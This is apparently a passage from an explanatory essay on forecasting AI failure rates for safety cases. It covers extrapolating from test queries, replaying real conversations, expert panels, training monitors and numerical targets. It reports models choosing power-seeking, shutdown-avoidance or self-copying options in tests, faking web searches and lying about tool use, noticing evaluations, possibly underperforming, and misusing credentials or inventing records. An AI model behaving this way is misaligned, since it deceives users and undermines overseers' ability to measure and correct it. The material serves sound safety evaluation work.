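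When the failure is a specific answer, researchers can calculate its probability without waiting for the model to produce it. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word, so they can multiply the probabilities of the words in the answer and get a figure as small as one in a million from a single pass.

The forecast then uses extreme value theory, as in the extrapolation from near misses to crashes. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, Jones and colleagues expect it to follow

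$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

and they find $C$ and $k$ by fitting a straight line to the ten highest queries in the sample, using logarithms of both sides.

Suppose a developer tries 1,000 queries and finds that one in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million ($10^{-6}$), and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula implies that it will shrink by a third again each time the fraction of queries falls by a further factor of ten.

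| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

Added up over all queries, this curve implies roughly one harmful answer per million. A test of one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would have had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding any failure, and finding none would have bounded the rate at 3 per 1,000.

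To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the remaining queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts for the single worst query were less reliable, missing by a factor of about 50 on average (on a logarithmic scale) across all settings. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the most extreme ones.

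Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour closer to that of an agent. A model answered multiple-choice questions under thousands of different standing instructions, and one option in each question was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were wrong by only 5 percentage points on average. But they acknowledge that choosing an option in an invented scenario may not reflect what a model does when the task is open-ended.

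The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. Hostile users who adapt will violate this assumption, as will ordinary users who find new uses for a model. Evaluation awareness is also a problem, because a probability measured on queries the model recognises as tests may differ from the probability in real use.

The forecasts also depend on very few data points. In the example, if the worst of the 1,000 queries had an elicitation probability of 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for a million queries would drop from 1 in 15 to 1 in 72. The researchers checked forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the sample. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion extrapolates by a factor of a million, and nobody has enough queries to verify it before deployment.

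### Simulating a deployment

Williams and colleagues use real conversations instead of invented queries. They take conversations with the previous model, with identifying information removed, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model writes the next reply. Another language model then counts how many replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and these rates are the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecast.

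For three releases of GPT-5 models, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Where a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. The new model was also about as unlikely to think it was being tested as it was in real use, because the conversations were real up to the last reply.

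For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that rates stay the same from one model to the next. Overall they were not, although they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed noticeably. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model pretended to search the web when it only needed to do a sum. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. For a dangerous behaviour, the same error would mean 352,000 cases per billion replies instead of the predicted 17,000.

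Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in tools such as web search. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that the estimates are more reliable for ordinary chat than for agents, whose work consists largely of using tools.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the forecasting exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 3.6 on average, which is surprisingly good for such old conversations. But in the six categories most closely connected to agents' work, such as lying about tool use, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others.

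To test agents, OpenAI now has a second language model simulate the tools, using a snapshot of the files and a record of the tools' real responses. If the simulated responses are inconsistent, the agent may notice that the environment is artificial and again recognise that it is being tested.

Sample size still limits this method. By the $3/r$ rule, 100,000 conversations without a single case of some behaviour would be consistent with a rate of up to 30,000 cases per billion conversations.

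Sheahan and Carroll also found that ranking 11 models by their results on WildChat gave almost the same order as ranking them with Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages invented scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. They suggest that both scores may mostly reflect common, minor faults, in which case the agreement is no evidence about which model is most likely to do something catastrophic.

### Experts on unfamiliar systems

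Test scores have to be translated into estimates of harm before they can support a safety claim, and experts can do this. Suppose a panel judges that a criminal group has a 2% chance of breaking into a hospital's network on each attempt, and a 3% chance with the help of an agent that can solve half of a standard set of hacking exercises. If the group makes 1,000 attempts a year, the agent's help would lead to about ten more break-ins. As with the nuclear panels, the experts answer questions narrower than the final one and can give reasons for their answers.

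Expert estimates are hard to check. Cooke's method scores experts on questions with known answers, but there are no known answers about real attacks involving a language model that has only just become able to solve half of the hacking exercises. By the time there are, a stronger model will probably have replaced it. The experts must also assume that the agent's score on the exercises measures what it can do, which is wrong if the agent performed below its ability or if real networks are harder to attack. The number of attempted attacks may also rise once agents make them cheap.

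Two of the cases above show how quickly informed judgement can go out of date. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. OpenAI's researchers were somewhat surprised that models behaved worse in the test of warnings than in real use. Two cases are too few to give an error rate for experts, but they suggest that experience with last year's models is a weak qualification for judging current ones.

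Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models of incident reports can't produce reliable risk estimates by themselves. They would give expert panels the simpler task of placing each kind of harm in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated". Public health agencies classify epidemics in a similar way when case counts are incomplete. A panel could plausibly agree that a kind of fraud is spreading, and a government could act on that. But the phases are too coarse for a safety case, and a harm that has never happened stays in the first phase however soon it may occur.

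### What OpenAI's safety case for training asks for

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives initial guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage at which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks. The guidelines do not cover a model's later use by staff or customers. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of safeguards, covering what the model learns, what it can access and who monitors it.

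Developers should have both AI agents and people check the training tasks, so that the model is not rewarded for cheating. They should track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits beyond which work must stop. They should test their containment by attacking it with models from the training run. They should also store the agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, and have a live monitor that catches nearly all harmful actions and can pause a run.

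Much of this evidence is about safeguards rather than the model's failure rate, like the audit pillar in the UN's vehicle rules. Some of it addresses assumptions that the statistical methods make but don't test. Unalterable transcripts make it more likely that someone can find every failure later, and tracking how often the model recognises that it is being tested shows how far to trust the results.

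A developer can measure the monitor's detection rate. If the monitor catches all of 300 staged harmful actions, the $3/n$ rule gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of actions of that kind. The result does not extend to kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to stage, just as a test campaign covers only the hazards on its list.

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, is unsure that the proposals would be enough but thinks that implementing them fully would be a great improvement. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research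 to internal use, or from internal use to customers.

OpenAI also plans to make adversarial audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases. In these audits, AI agents with a large computing budget search for ways to make a model misbehave. OpenAI reports that they have so far found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. Like adaptive stress testing of a truck, this search finds failures to fix but can't bound the failure rate.

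### Should there be a numerical target?

An aircraft maker has to meet a stated probability limit for each catastrophic failure condition. People disagree about whether AI developers should face a similar requirement, and the evidence in this section supports parts of both positions.

The main argument for using a number is that the claim can then be refuted. We know that OpenAI's researchers mispredicted the rate of calculator hacking only because they wrote down 1.7 per 100,000 before comparing it with real conversations. The same comparison would not have refuted a claim that the habit would be "rare". To set a target, the developer must also choose a unit of exposure. A regulator can then work backwards from the target, as in the conservative Bayesian method, to the confidence the developer must have had before testing.

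Nobody can produce the evidence needed to show that an AI agent meets a target of one catastrophe per billion tasks. Each new use brings new situations, each new version changes the system, and hostile users choose their inputs. Engineers also can't calculate the figure from the measured failure rates of parts, as they can for an aircraft, because a language model has no such parts. A developer required to show such a figure would probably reach it by multiplying optimistic guesses.

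A measurement is also useful only if others can check it. OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, to be set partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The published values come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposed limits apply to capability rather than failure rates, but outsiders would have the same difficulty verifying a failure rate that a company measures on private conversations with its own grading model.

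At present, targets make most sense for quantities that occur often enough to count, such as the rate of common misbehaviours, the share of staged harmful actions that a monitor catches, and the error of earlier forecasts. A regulator could require a developer to publish its forecasts before each release and the actual rates afterwards. After several releases, outsiders would know how far to trust the next forecast, but only for behaviours frequent enough to have appeared in the record.
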